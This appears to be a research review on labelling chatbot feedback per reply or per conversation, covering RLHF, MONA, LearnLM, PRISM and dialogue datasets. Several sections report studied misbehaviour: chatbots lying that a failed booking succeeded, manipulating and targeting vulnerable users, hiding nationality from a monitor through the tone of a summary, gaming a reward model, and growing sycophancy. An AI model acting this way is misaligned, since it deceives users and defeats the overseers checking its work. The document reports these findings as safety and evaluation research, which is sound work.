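The harms that worry Anderson and colleagues can also appear only after the conversation ends. A user who leaves a chat feeling reassured may rate it highly and regret it a month later, so a rating of the whole conversation would miss the harm too. The least demanding of their suggested remedies still rates single replies but changes the question, for instance by asking whether the reply offers support without endorsing the user's view. A more demanding one trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most demanding compares whole conversations by what users later report, such as how much they regret. Anderson and colleagues want all this to be an optional mode, partly because a chatbot trained for people's own good could become paternalistic.

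### How a conversation's score can reward steering

Suppose the assistant in the dinner example begins by warning that menus for a child with coeliac disease are very hard to get right and usually take several attempts. It then produces an ordinary menu. The user, who expected worse, is delighted and gives the conversation 5 out of 5. If conversations that open with the warning keep scoring higher, training will make the warning more common, even though no rater has approved of it or noticed what it does. If raters had compared single replies instead, the warning might well have lost to a reply that just gave the menu.

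Training on the final score rewards a clarifying question for the better answer that follows it, but it rewards a manipulative first move in the same way if that move also raises the score.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what chatbots learn from users who reward the wrong things. Most of their experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. They repeated the following cycle:

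1. The chatbot talks to a user played by another language model, starting from one of about 128,000 prepared situations.
2. The simulated user rates each of the chatbot's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers average the ratings over the conversation.
4. The top sixteenth of conversations become good examples and the bottom sixteenth become bad ones. Every reply in a conversation gets the same verdict.
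5. Training makes replies like the good ones more likely and replies like the bad ones less likely.

Training on ratings of single replies was enough to produce extreme flattery. In one setting, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rated the chatbot highly when it gave that support. Within a few training cycles, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

Two other settings lasted two turns. In one, the chatbot tries to make a booking for the user, but the booking tool always fails, which the user can't see. Simulated users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped making false claims and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit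 New York in this weather. That question seems considerate to anyone unaware that the booking failed. The filtering model had information about the failure and instructions to watch for hidden errors, but it still failed to remove much of this steering.

In the other two-turn setting, a user asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they do it, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks in its first reply, which made users more likely to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues built this effect into the simulation and admit that it is unrealistic.

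The chatbots also learned to target vulnerable users. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them while treating everyone else properly. In that test, background notes described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. In another, half the users were vulnerable and both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. When the opening messages contained only faint clues, the chatbot had difficulty distinguishing the groups in one turn but could do so easily in two.

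So longer conversations can give a chatbot more information about whom to exploit. But when Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, though training was unstable at that length. They expect longer spans to become more dangerous as training methods improve. Their study included no real users, and they claim only that some people would reward a chatbot in these ways.

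### What people label and what training optimises

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to rate single messages but chose their training examples by conversation. Developers can choose the unit that raters label separately from the span over which training optimises the policy, and can combine the two in at least four ways.

| Label describes | Training optimises one reply | Training optimises the conversation |
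|---|---|---|
| One reply | Standard RLHF | Williams and colleagues |
| A finished conversation | Google's played-out labels | Google's conversation-level training |

The labelled unit limits what a rater can notice, while the span over which training adds up rewards determines whether later rewards count towards earlier replies. Training favours steering only if something later in the conversation can raise the reward for an earlier message. This can happen if training adds up rewards over several turns, or if the rater has seen how the conversation ended before labelling the reply.

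### MONA: a forecast in place of the outcome

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method that blocks both routes. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two steps to get a high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step *i* to maximise the expected total of present and future rewards, while MONA considers only that step:

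$$\text{Ordinary:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right] \qquad\quad \text{MONA:}\;\; \max_{\pi}\, \left[r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)\right]$$

Here *s* is the situation (in a chat, the conversation so far), *a* is the action (a reply), γ sets how much future rewards count, and *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward. The approval *r*ᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. A clarifying question can therefore still earn a reward if the overseer can see why it would be useful, but the assistant that lowers expectations gets no reward from the user's later delight.

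In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

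With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, which the model summarised as a very low ratio of debt to income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. The monitor gave almost no penalty, below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality.

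MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the reward for the decision back to the summary. Changing the nationality then made almost no difference. The model scored lower than the ordinary one, but about as high as a model can without using nationality. The researchers ran each method five times.

The hidden signal returned when they replaced the forecast with an outcome. A frozen model made the decision from each summary, and that decision served as the approval. Training still covered one step at a time, but it again gave higher rewards to summaries that revealed the nationality. Google's played-out labels for teaching dialogues work in much the same way, since the judge compared finished conversations and the result was credited to a single reply. These labels can therefore reward steering too.

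MONA's main drawback is that the model won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from the program AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, in which AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting the move's value would have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best policy if the forecasts are perfect, but a rater's forecasts for clarifying questions may be far from perfect.

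Google's simpler turn-level baseline resembled MONA, because a judge predicted each reply's effect and training covered one reply at a time. It lost to conversation-level training, and the margin roughly indicates how much performance this approach gives up. However, the same judge supplied the training labels and decided the winner, so part of the margin could come from tricks that worked on that judge.

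A compromise is to train an agent to look a few steps ahead. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in a simple grid game where the agent could cheat by blocking a camera. Looking further ahead helped when the forecasts were poor, but it also made cheating more likely. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

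MONA also doesn't stop flattery within a single reply. An overseer who likes agreement will approve of replies that agree with them, and training still rewards the model for making its reply look more promising than it is.

### A reward model gamed over four replies

Optimising over a longer span doesn't fix a reward model's faults either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor, using a Bradley–Terry reward model built from psychologists' preferences. They measured the counsellor's real progress with MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations.

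During training on one reply at a time, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, and the reward model could not detect how many others began the same way.

Training over several turns gave much the same result. Baldo and colleagues had another language model play the patient while the counsellor wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, which might have helped by letting it penalise repetition, and the counsellor trained on the average score. MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept climbing. The counsellor also had some of the same bad habits, such as packing several questions into one message.

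With the longer span, the reward model still scored one reply at a time, and training averaged up to four of those scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a reward model trained on labels for whole conversations, which might detect more repetition or have other weaknesses. The experiment also covers only one reward model and one kind of conversation.

Training over several turns usually needs a simulated user, which gives the policy something else to exploit. In a *LOGIGEN* (2026) experiment, an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards in training but got worse on a separate benchmark, while an agent trained with a more varied simulator did not get worse. Exploiting the simulator is unlikely to be the main cause of the counsellor's decline, since the same decline occurred in single-reply training, which used no simulated patient.

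Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model with about 15,000 new pairs that targeted the habits they had found. The counsellor exploited the new version too, mostly in different ways.

Raters would miss some habits whether they labelled single replies, turns or whole conversations. In a creative-writing version of the experiment, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A rater who reads only one story or conversation has no reason to object. To catch such habits, Baldo and colleagues had a language model read 32 outputs together every five training steps and write penalties for patterns that the reward model seemed to favour. With the penalties, the counsellor averaged 3.84 on MindEval over the last quarter of single-reply training, compared with 3.39 without them. Its scores also stayed high when it trained over several turns.

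## Collecting both: Google's AI tutor, PRISM and other two-level schemes

Some projects label both single replies and whole conversations, either to serve different purposes or to check one set of labels against the other. The best-documented example is an AI tutor that Google has been developing since 2024. Tutoring is hard to rate with any unit of annotation, because a hint that makes a student think can look less helpful than the answer.

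### Three ways to rate a tutor

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) compared LearnLM-Tutor, which Google made by training Gemini 1.0 further for teaching, with Gemini 1.0 prompted to act as a tutor. The researchers collected both turn and conversation ratings because they expected turn ratings to be easier to give and to need less expertise, and conversation ratings to reveal more about the teaching.

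For the turn ratings, learners chatted with a tutor for 45 minutes about a video they had chosen. Education experts then read the conversations one message at a time and decided, for each of nine qualities, whether the tutor should show it at that point and, if so, whether it did. A tutor therefore wasn't marked down for failing to correct a mistake when the student hadn't made one.

For the conversation ratings, people with graduate-level knowledge of a subject played the same student with both tutors. Experts read each pair of conversations and rated their agreement with 27 statements about each conversation. They then compared the two on five broad questions, such as which tutor helped the student more.

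| | Turn ratings | Conversation ratings | Paired judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,085 replies from 97 conversations | Pairs of role-played conversations | 189 pairs from the same study |
| Questions | 9 | 27 | 5 |
| Significant differences | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| What differed | Keeping the student active | Asking questions, giving the student openings | Everything except accuracy |

Nearly 140,000 turn ratings produced fewer significant differences than 189 pairs of conversations. But the paired judgments had an advantage because both tutors faced the same scenario and role-player, which removes much of the variation between students. Jurenka and colleagues also corrected the turn and conversation ratings for the number of questions tested, and mention no such correction for the paired judgments. The broad questions overlap, so four significant results may reflect one general preference.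 Raters had also answered 54 questions about the two conversations before comparing them, so a comparison without those questions might be less sensitive.

All three methods favoured LearnLM-Tutor, and both detailed methods suggest that it did more to get students to take part.

The turn ratings had an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for LearnLM-Tutor and 0.33 for Gemini, but agreement varied greatly between qualities. Alpha was at least 0.55 for explaining concepts and for keeping the student active, which a rater can usually see in the message itself, and close to zero for inspiring interest, identifying the student's goal and monitoring motivation. A tutor may monitor motivation over several messages without any one of them showing it, so a developer would do better to ask raters about it once, at the end of the conversation.

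Turn ratings can also fail to show that a tutor does something too often. Earlier versions of LearnLM-Tutor frustrated learners with unnecessary questions, although turn raters might well have credited each question with keeping the student active. The conversation ratings included a statement about asking too many questions and another about the opposite fault, giving away answers too quickly. As the team steered the tutor away from needless questions, its ratings for that fault improved, but it did worse on giving away answers.

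### Turn labels for training, conversation judgments for testing

In its next report, *LearnLM* (2024), Google's team used the two units for different purposes. For the tutor's training, raters labelled individual replies by how well they followed written teaching instructions, such as not revealing the answer. The team trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. The instructions make single replies easier to rate, because a rater can check a reply against a stated standard instead of guessing where the conversation will lead.

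To test the tutor, the team returned to rating whole conversations. Education experts played students in 49 scenarios, holding 2,360 conversations of at least ten messages each. A separate group of experts made 10,192 assessments, and about three people reviewed each pair of conversations. The analysis accounted for repeated ratings by the same person, so the large number of assessments shouldn't overstate the certainty of the results.

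The experts preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it was based on, with an average preference strength (not a win rate) of 13% on a seven-point scale. So training that relied partly on turn labels can improve whole conversations. But LearnLM also learned from example conversations, and the team didn't train a version on conversation-level preferences, so we can't tell from this result which unit is better for training.

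The people who had played the students saw little difference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, found the same gap between role-players and experts. When asked which model had better helped them reach their learning goal, the role-players ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equally. Experts who read the same conversations ranked Gemini first. One role-player wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

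Both groups were educators judging whole conversations, so neither their profession nor the unit they rated explains the disagreement. Playing the student seems to have made people value quick help more. A developer who collects labels for both turns and conversations should therefore avoid taking the turn labels from participants and the conversation labels from readers, because any disagreement between the labels could then come from either the unit or the rater's role.

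In Chatbot Arena, a visitor sends the same message to both models at each turn, so neither model can lead the conversation in its own direction. Google's participants instead finished with one tutor before starting with the other, so a tutor that asked a good question could use the answer.

### From ratings to exam questions

Expert ratings measure whether teaching looks good, and the LearnLM team acknowledged that it was unclear how well those ratings translate into learning. Google has since run trials in schools.

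*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial on the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. LearnLM drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. The tutors' decisions provided a turn-level label for all 3,617 drafts. Tutors sent 76.4% of the drafts unchanged or with one or two characters altered.

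The edits show that a turn-level label can capture a fault in the whole conversation if the rater follows it live. Tutors made 44% of their edits to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking reasonable questions after the pupil had lost patience. Each substantial edit also yields a training pair, with LearnLM's draft as the rejected reply and the tutor's version as the preferred one.

After help from the supervised LearnLM, pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone. The difference of 5.5 percentage points has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so it could be zero. The difference also reflects LearnLM and a tutor working together. The approval rate can't show how pupils would have done if the other quarter of the drafts had been sent unedited.

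*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports a larger trial with 1,763 students. Over eight weeks, those who used Gemini's Guided Learning mode gained 0.258 standard deviations in mathematics relative to a control group. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages, and students were trying to build understanding in 91% of conversations. These percentages describe the tutoring at the message and conversation levels, but they don't show that the questions caused the gain. Testing that would require a trial comparing tutors that ask questions at different rates. Such a trial could also show whether turn ratings or conversation ratings better predict what students learn.

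### PRISM: scores at every turn and a comment at the end

The people who rated replies for PRISM judged their own conversations, unlike Google's expert raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects, where the researchers expected disagreement.

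A participant wrote an opening message and saw replies from up to four models. They scored each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show them the number. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which wrote two replies to every later message, and the participant scored both.

At the end, participants answered two sets of questions about the opening turn, covering qualities such as factuality, fluency and creativity. In one set they rated how well the winning model had performed in that turn, and in the other they indicated why they had chosen it over its rivals. Only the final request for written feedback covered the conversation as a whole, and responses averaged 29 words.

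PRISM therefore has no overall score to compare with its turn scores. To test whether the last reply affects the overall judgment more than earlier ones, for example, a researcher would first have to turn the comments into ratings. Rating the whole conversation on a single slider would have taken each participant a few seconds.

Most of PRISM's possible comparisons also come from the opening turn, where four scored replies make six pairs. Each later turn has two scored replies, which make one pair. Conversations averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so if a developer used every pair, roughly 70% would compare replies to an opening message, with no history for the model to contradict or repeat. Kirk and colleagues found smaller differences between scores after the first turn, when both replies came from the same model.

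### PRISM-X: from turn scores to better conversations

Two years later, some of the same people tested models trained on this data. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, using direct preference optimisation. This method makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's preferences together. The personalised version also learned a short code for each participant, which let it adapt to that person's past scores.

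In each trial, 530 returning participants sent one message to four models and chose the best reply. They then talked to all four in parallel for at least two minutes, ranked the conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. Two of the four models were the original Llama and one that received a description of the user in its prompt.

| Compared with the original Llama | Trained on everyone's preferences | Personalised |
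|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning on the first reply | 1.31 times | 1.46 times |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Conversation rating | +4.3 points | +5.8 points |

Training on turn-level preferences evidently helped beyond the opening reply, at least in conversations of about five exchanges. Some of the later advantage may be due to participants having picked a favourite before the conversations began. The study also did not include a model trained on conversation-level labels, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

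The trained models had also become more flattering. An AI grader scored them 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, such as claiming to share the user's experiences. They also wrote longer replies. Having participants rate the whole conversation didn't correct for the flattery, because they also rated more sycophantic conversations higher, by about 2.3 points for each point of sycophancy.

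Multiplying the two figures suggests that sycophancy accounts for about one point of the trained models' average lead of roughly seven points over the other two, and greater specificity for about two. These associations don't prove what caused people's preferences, but they suggest that flattery was a smaller part of the gain than useful detail. If ratings at both levels reward flattery, a developer can't detect it by comparing them and needs a separate test.

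*PRISM-X* also gives an idea of how much disagreement to expect from noise alone. Kirk and colleagues compared each participant's ratings of four conversations with that person's ranking of them in the same sitting. The top-rated model was ranked first only 69% of the time. A turn score and a dialogue score may therefore disagree even if the two levels measure the same thing.

### Three turns, then the dialogue

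A more direct way to relate the two levels is to have the same people give both labels. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and treated the recommender as the system. For each conversation, five crowdworkers rated three selected replies for relevance and interest, then rated the whole dialogue on a new page and couldn't go back. The researchers wanted to keep the turn labels from biasing the dialogue ratings and to stop people from revising the turn labels afterwards.

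The table shows how each rating correlated with the overall impression, which was scored from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much of the variation in overall impressions a regression using that rating could explain.

| Rating | Level | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Turn | 0.56 | 57% |
| Interestingness | Turn | 0.36 | 26% |
| Understanding | Dialogue | 0.79 | 63% |
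| Task completion | Dialogue | 0.83 | 69% |
| Interest arousal | Dialogue | 0.83 | 70% |
| Efficiency | Dialogue | 0.57 | 32% |

The correlations greatly understate how well turn ratings predict the overall impression. Siro and colleagues correlated each of the three turns separately with that impression and averaged the results, so 0.56 measures how well a rating of one reply predicts it. For the dialogue ratings, the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation. Squaring the correlation for relevance gives only 32%, not the regression's 57%, so the regression presumably used all three turns together. If so, three relevance ratings predict the overall impression nearly as well as one rating of whether the system understood the user.

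In the regression, the four dialogue ratings explained 82.5% of the variation in the overall score, and adding the turn ratings raised this only to 84.4%. Turn labels would therefore add little here for a developer who wants to predict the overall score, though they could still help find the reply that went wrong. The dialogue ratings also had an advantage because people gave them together with their overall impression.

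In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi used nearly the same procedure to create the FED dataset. For each of 124 conversations with a human or one of two chatbots, Meena and Mitsuku, five crowdworkers rated three replies and then the full conversation. The order of the three speakers by average overall rating was different for replies than for full conversations.

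| | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Whole conversation | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |

Raters scored Meena's replies higher than a human's when judging them one at a time, especially for being interesting and specific. Over the whole conversation, humans got higher ratings for variety and for discussing topics in depth. Someone who answers "me too" and then lets the other person talk may get a low score for that reply but a high one for the conversation. However, the comparison uses only three replies per conversation, and a different selection could have narrowed the gap.

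### Does rating turns first colour the overall score?

Preventing people from going back keeps their turn labels unchanged, but having given those labels can still affect the overall score. A person who has just marked three replies as irrelevant may feel obliged to give a low overall score. Answering questions about each turn may also lead them to read more carefully or give more weight to relevance.

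The FED results show that the effect isn't overwhelming, since the same people rated Meena above humans on turns and below them overall. There may still be some effect, because the overall gap between humans and Meena might have been even wider without the turn ratings.

A study could test whether scoring individual turns changes the overall score by randomly assigning half the raters to score turns first and the other half to give only an overall score. If scores have a standard deviation of about one point on a five-point scale, reliably detecting an average shift of 0.2 points would take around 390 raters or independent ratings in each group. The study should also compare how closely each group's overall scores track another measure, such as task success, because scoring turns first could change that relationship without changing the average score.

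*DynaEval* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a paper on automatic evaluation, argues that the ideal is to judge the whole dialogue before judging its turns. If human raters work in this order, knowing the ending helps them explain a bad overall score, but it makes their turn ratings less suitable as training labels because those ratings can reward steering the conversation.

So the order in which raters give the two labels should depend on which label matters more. For training data, they can label each reply before they see the next message. For an evaluation that depends on the overall score, they can give that score first, or different people can give the two labels, though two people then have to read each conversation.

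### Do a few turns decide the experience?

Labelling every reply wastes effort if only one or two determine how a user feels about a conversation. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) that a few key turns may dominate the experience and that a conversation-level score can dilute their effect. Their benchmark, PersTurnBench, uses 6,474 replies that 90 users rated in their own conversations about planning trips, recipes, gifts and learning.

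The argument is plausible, but PersTurnBench doesn't test it. Researchers would also need an overall score for each of the same conversations, to check whether the worst reply's score predicts it better than the average reply score does. Examples from voice assistants are mixed. One wrongly charged taxi ride can ruin a conversation, while a misunderstood sports question may hardly matter once the assistant corrects the mistake.

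The benchmark offers better evidence that turn ratings are personal. An AI judge with no information about the user's tastes reached a correlation of at most 0.21 with the user's ratings. A judge with notes on the user's past ratings reached 0.36. But simply reusing the score the user had given a similar past reply reached 0.33, so much of the benefit may come from knowing whether someone rates generously. Anyone combining turn labels from several people should allow for such habits, for instance by subtracting each person's average.

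Few turns stand out in USS, a much larger dataset. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had annotators rate 6,800 dialogues, both exchange by exchange and overall. USS contains only conversations in which software had detected a negative emotion, yet 83% of the exchange ratings were a 3 out of 5, and fewer than 9% were a 1 or 2. Most of the turn-level effort therefore went into rating unremarkable exchanges.

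Dialogue scores alone can miss unsatisfying turns. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that experts were satisfied with the conversations overall but marked about 12% of the turns as unsatisfying.

### Combining the labels

Developers can combine the labels in training by giving one reward model two kinds of example. Suppose the model gives reply *y* after history *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), and adds up the scores in a conversation *C* to get its total, *R*(*C*). If raters preferred reply A to B and conversation C to D, training can minimise

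$$\mathcal{L} = w_t \,\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)\right] + w_d \,\operatorname{mean}\left[\ell\!\left(\frac{R(C) - R(D)}{s}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$$

The function ℓ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, *s* is the noise scale of the dialogue labels, and *w*ₜ and *w*_d set how much each level counts. Averaging each kind of label separately matters because summing the losses would give a conversation with fifteen turn labels and one dialogue label fifteen times as many turn terms as dialogue terms.

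The dialogue comparisons, unlike choices between replies to the same history, can teach the model which histories put a conversation in a good position. To benefit from this, the developer must also train the assistant over whole conversations.

A joint loss differs from Meta's 1:5 mix of turn and dialogue judgments, which averaged two results afterward. When a conversation's score isn't just the sum of its reply scores, the model also needs a term that depends on the whole conversation.

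Choosing the weights is harder. Bodigutla and colleagues' satisfaction model learns them from the noise at each level, which also puts the two losses on a common scale. This gives more weight to whichever label is easier to predict, which may not be the one that matters. For instance, raters' opinions on grammar may be very predictable but have little to do with whether users got what they wanted. A safer method is to try several weightings and keep the one that best predicts new judgments of whole conversations, preferably from people who supplied none of the training labels.

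For evaluation, it makes sense to collect dialogue scores first and add turn labels only where they are likely to be informative, such as in conversations with low scores or those on which raters disagree. One rater may have noticed a fault that the others missed, or they may disagree about how much it matters. Jurenka and colleagues used a similar filter for fact-checking. General raters first picked out the messages that contained claims anyone could verify online, and only those went to subject experts.

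A random sample of the other conversations should get turn labels too. Otherwise the developer never finds faults in conversations that people liked, and overestimates how common the known faults are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations have low or split scores. The developer labels all 200, plus a random 80 of the remaining 800, and finds contradictions in 100 of the first group and 4 of the second. Pooling the two groups gives a rate of 37% (104 of 280). But each conversation in the random sample represents ten, so the correct estimate is 140 in 1,000, or 14%.

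When a conversation has both turn scores and an overall score, large disagreements between them are worth checking. Good turn scores with a poor overall score may mean that the assistant repeated itself, contradicted itself or never finished the task. Poor turn scores with a good overall score may mean that the assistant recovered well, or that the rater was being polite. Either pattern can also be a rating mistake. If a second person rates some of the same conversations at both levels, the developer can see how often such gaps arise by chance and investigate only the larger ones.

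### Splitting 100 hours

At the speeds of Emory's annotators, 100 hours of annotation would produce about 2,140 sets of dialogue scores, or 300 full turn passes in which an annotator scores every reply on eight qualities. A developer could also split the time, using 70 hours for 1,500 sets of dialogue scores and 30 hours for 90 turn passes.

The mixed plan loses little precision on the overall comparison. Suppose the developer is comparing two chatbots, and scores vary by about one point on a five-point scale. If every score came from a separate conversation, 2,140 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 points. With 1,500 conversations, the difference would have to be 0.14 points for the same chance of detection.

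But someone also has to hold the conversations. At 8 minutes each, 1,500 of them would take 200 hours, twice the time budgeted for rating. Holding only 500 would take 67 hours, and having three people score each one would show where raters disagree. However, scores of the same conversation would not be independent. If half the variation comes from the conversations and half from the raters, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.2 points.

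The 90 turn passes are most useful if the developer chooses the conversations carefully. Suppose five of the 500 conversations contain a serious fault, and all five are among the 100 with the lowest or most divided scores. Ninety passes on conversations chosen at random would include at least one of the five 63% of the time. Sixty passes on conversations chosen at random from those 100 would do so 99% of the time, leaving 30 passes for the other 400. In practice, some faults will be in conversations that everyone liked, so the advantage will be smaller.

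If only one quality matters, a turn pass takes about 2.5 minutes, and the same 30 hours would cover all 500 conversations. If the labels are for training, ninety passes over conversations with 15 replies each would cover only 1,350 replies, far fewer than the tens of thousands of comparisons in most published preference datasets. A developer would then spend most of the hours comparing replies and keep a smaller number of conversation judgments for testing, as Google did with LearnLM.
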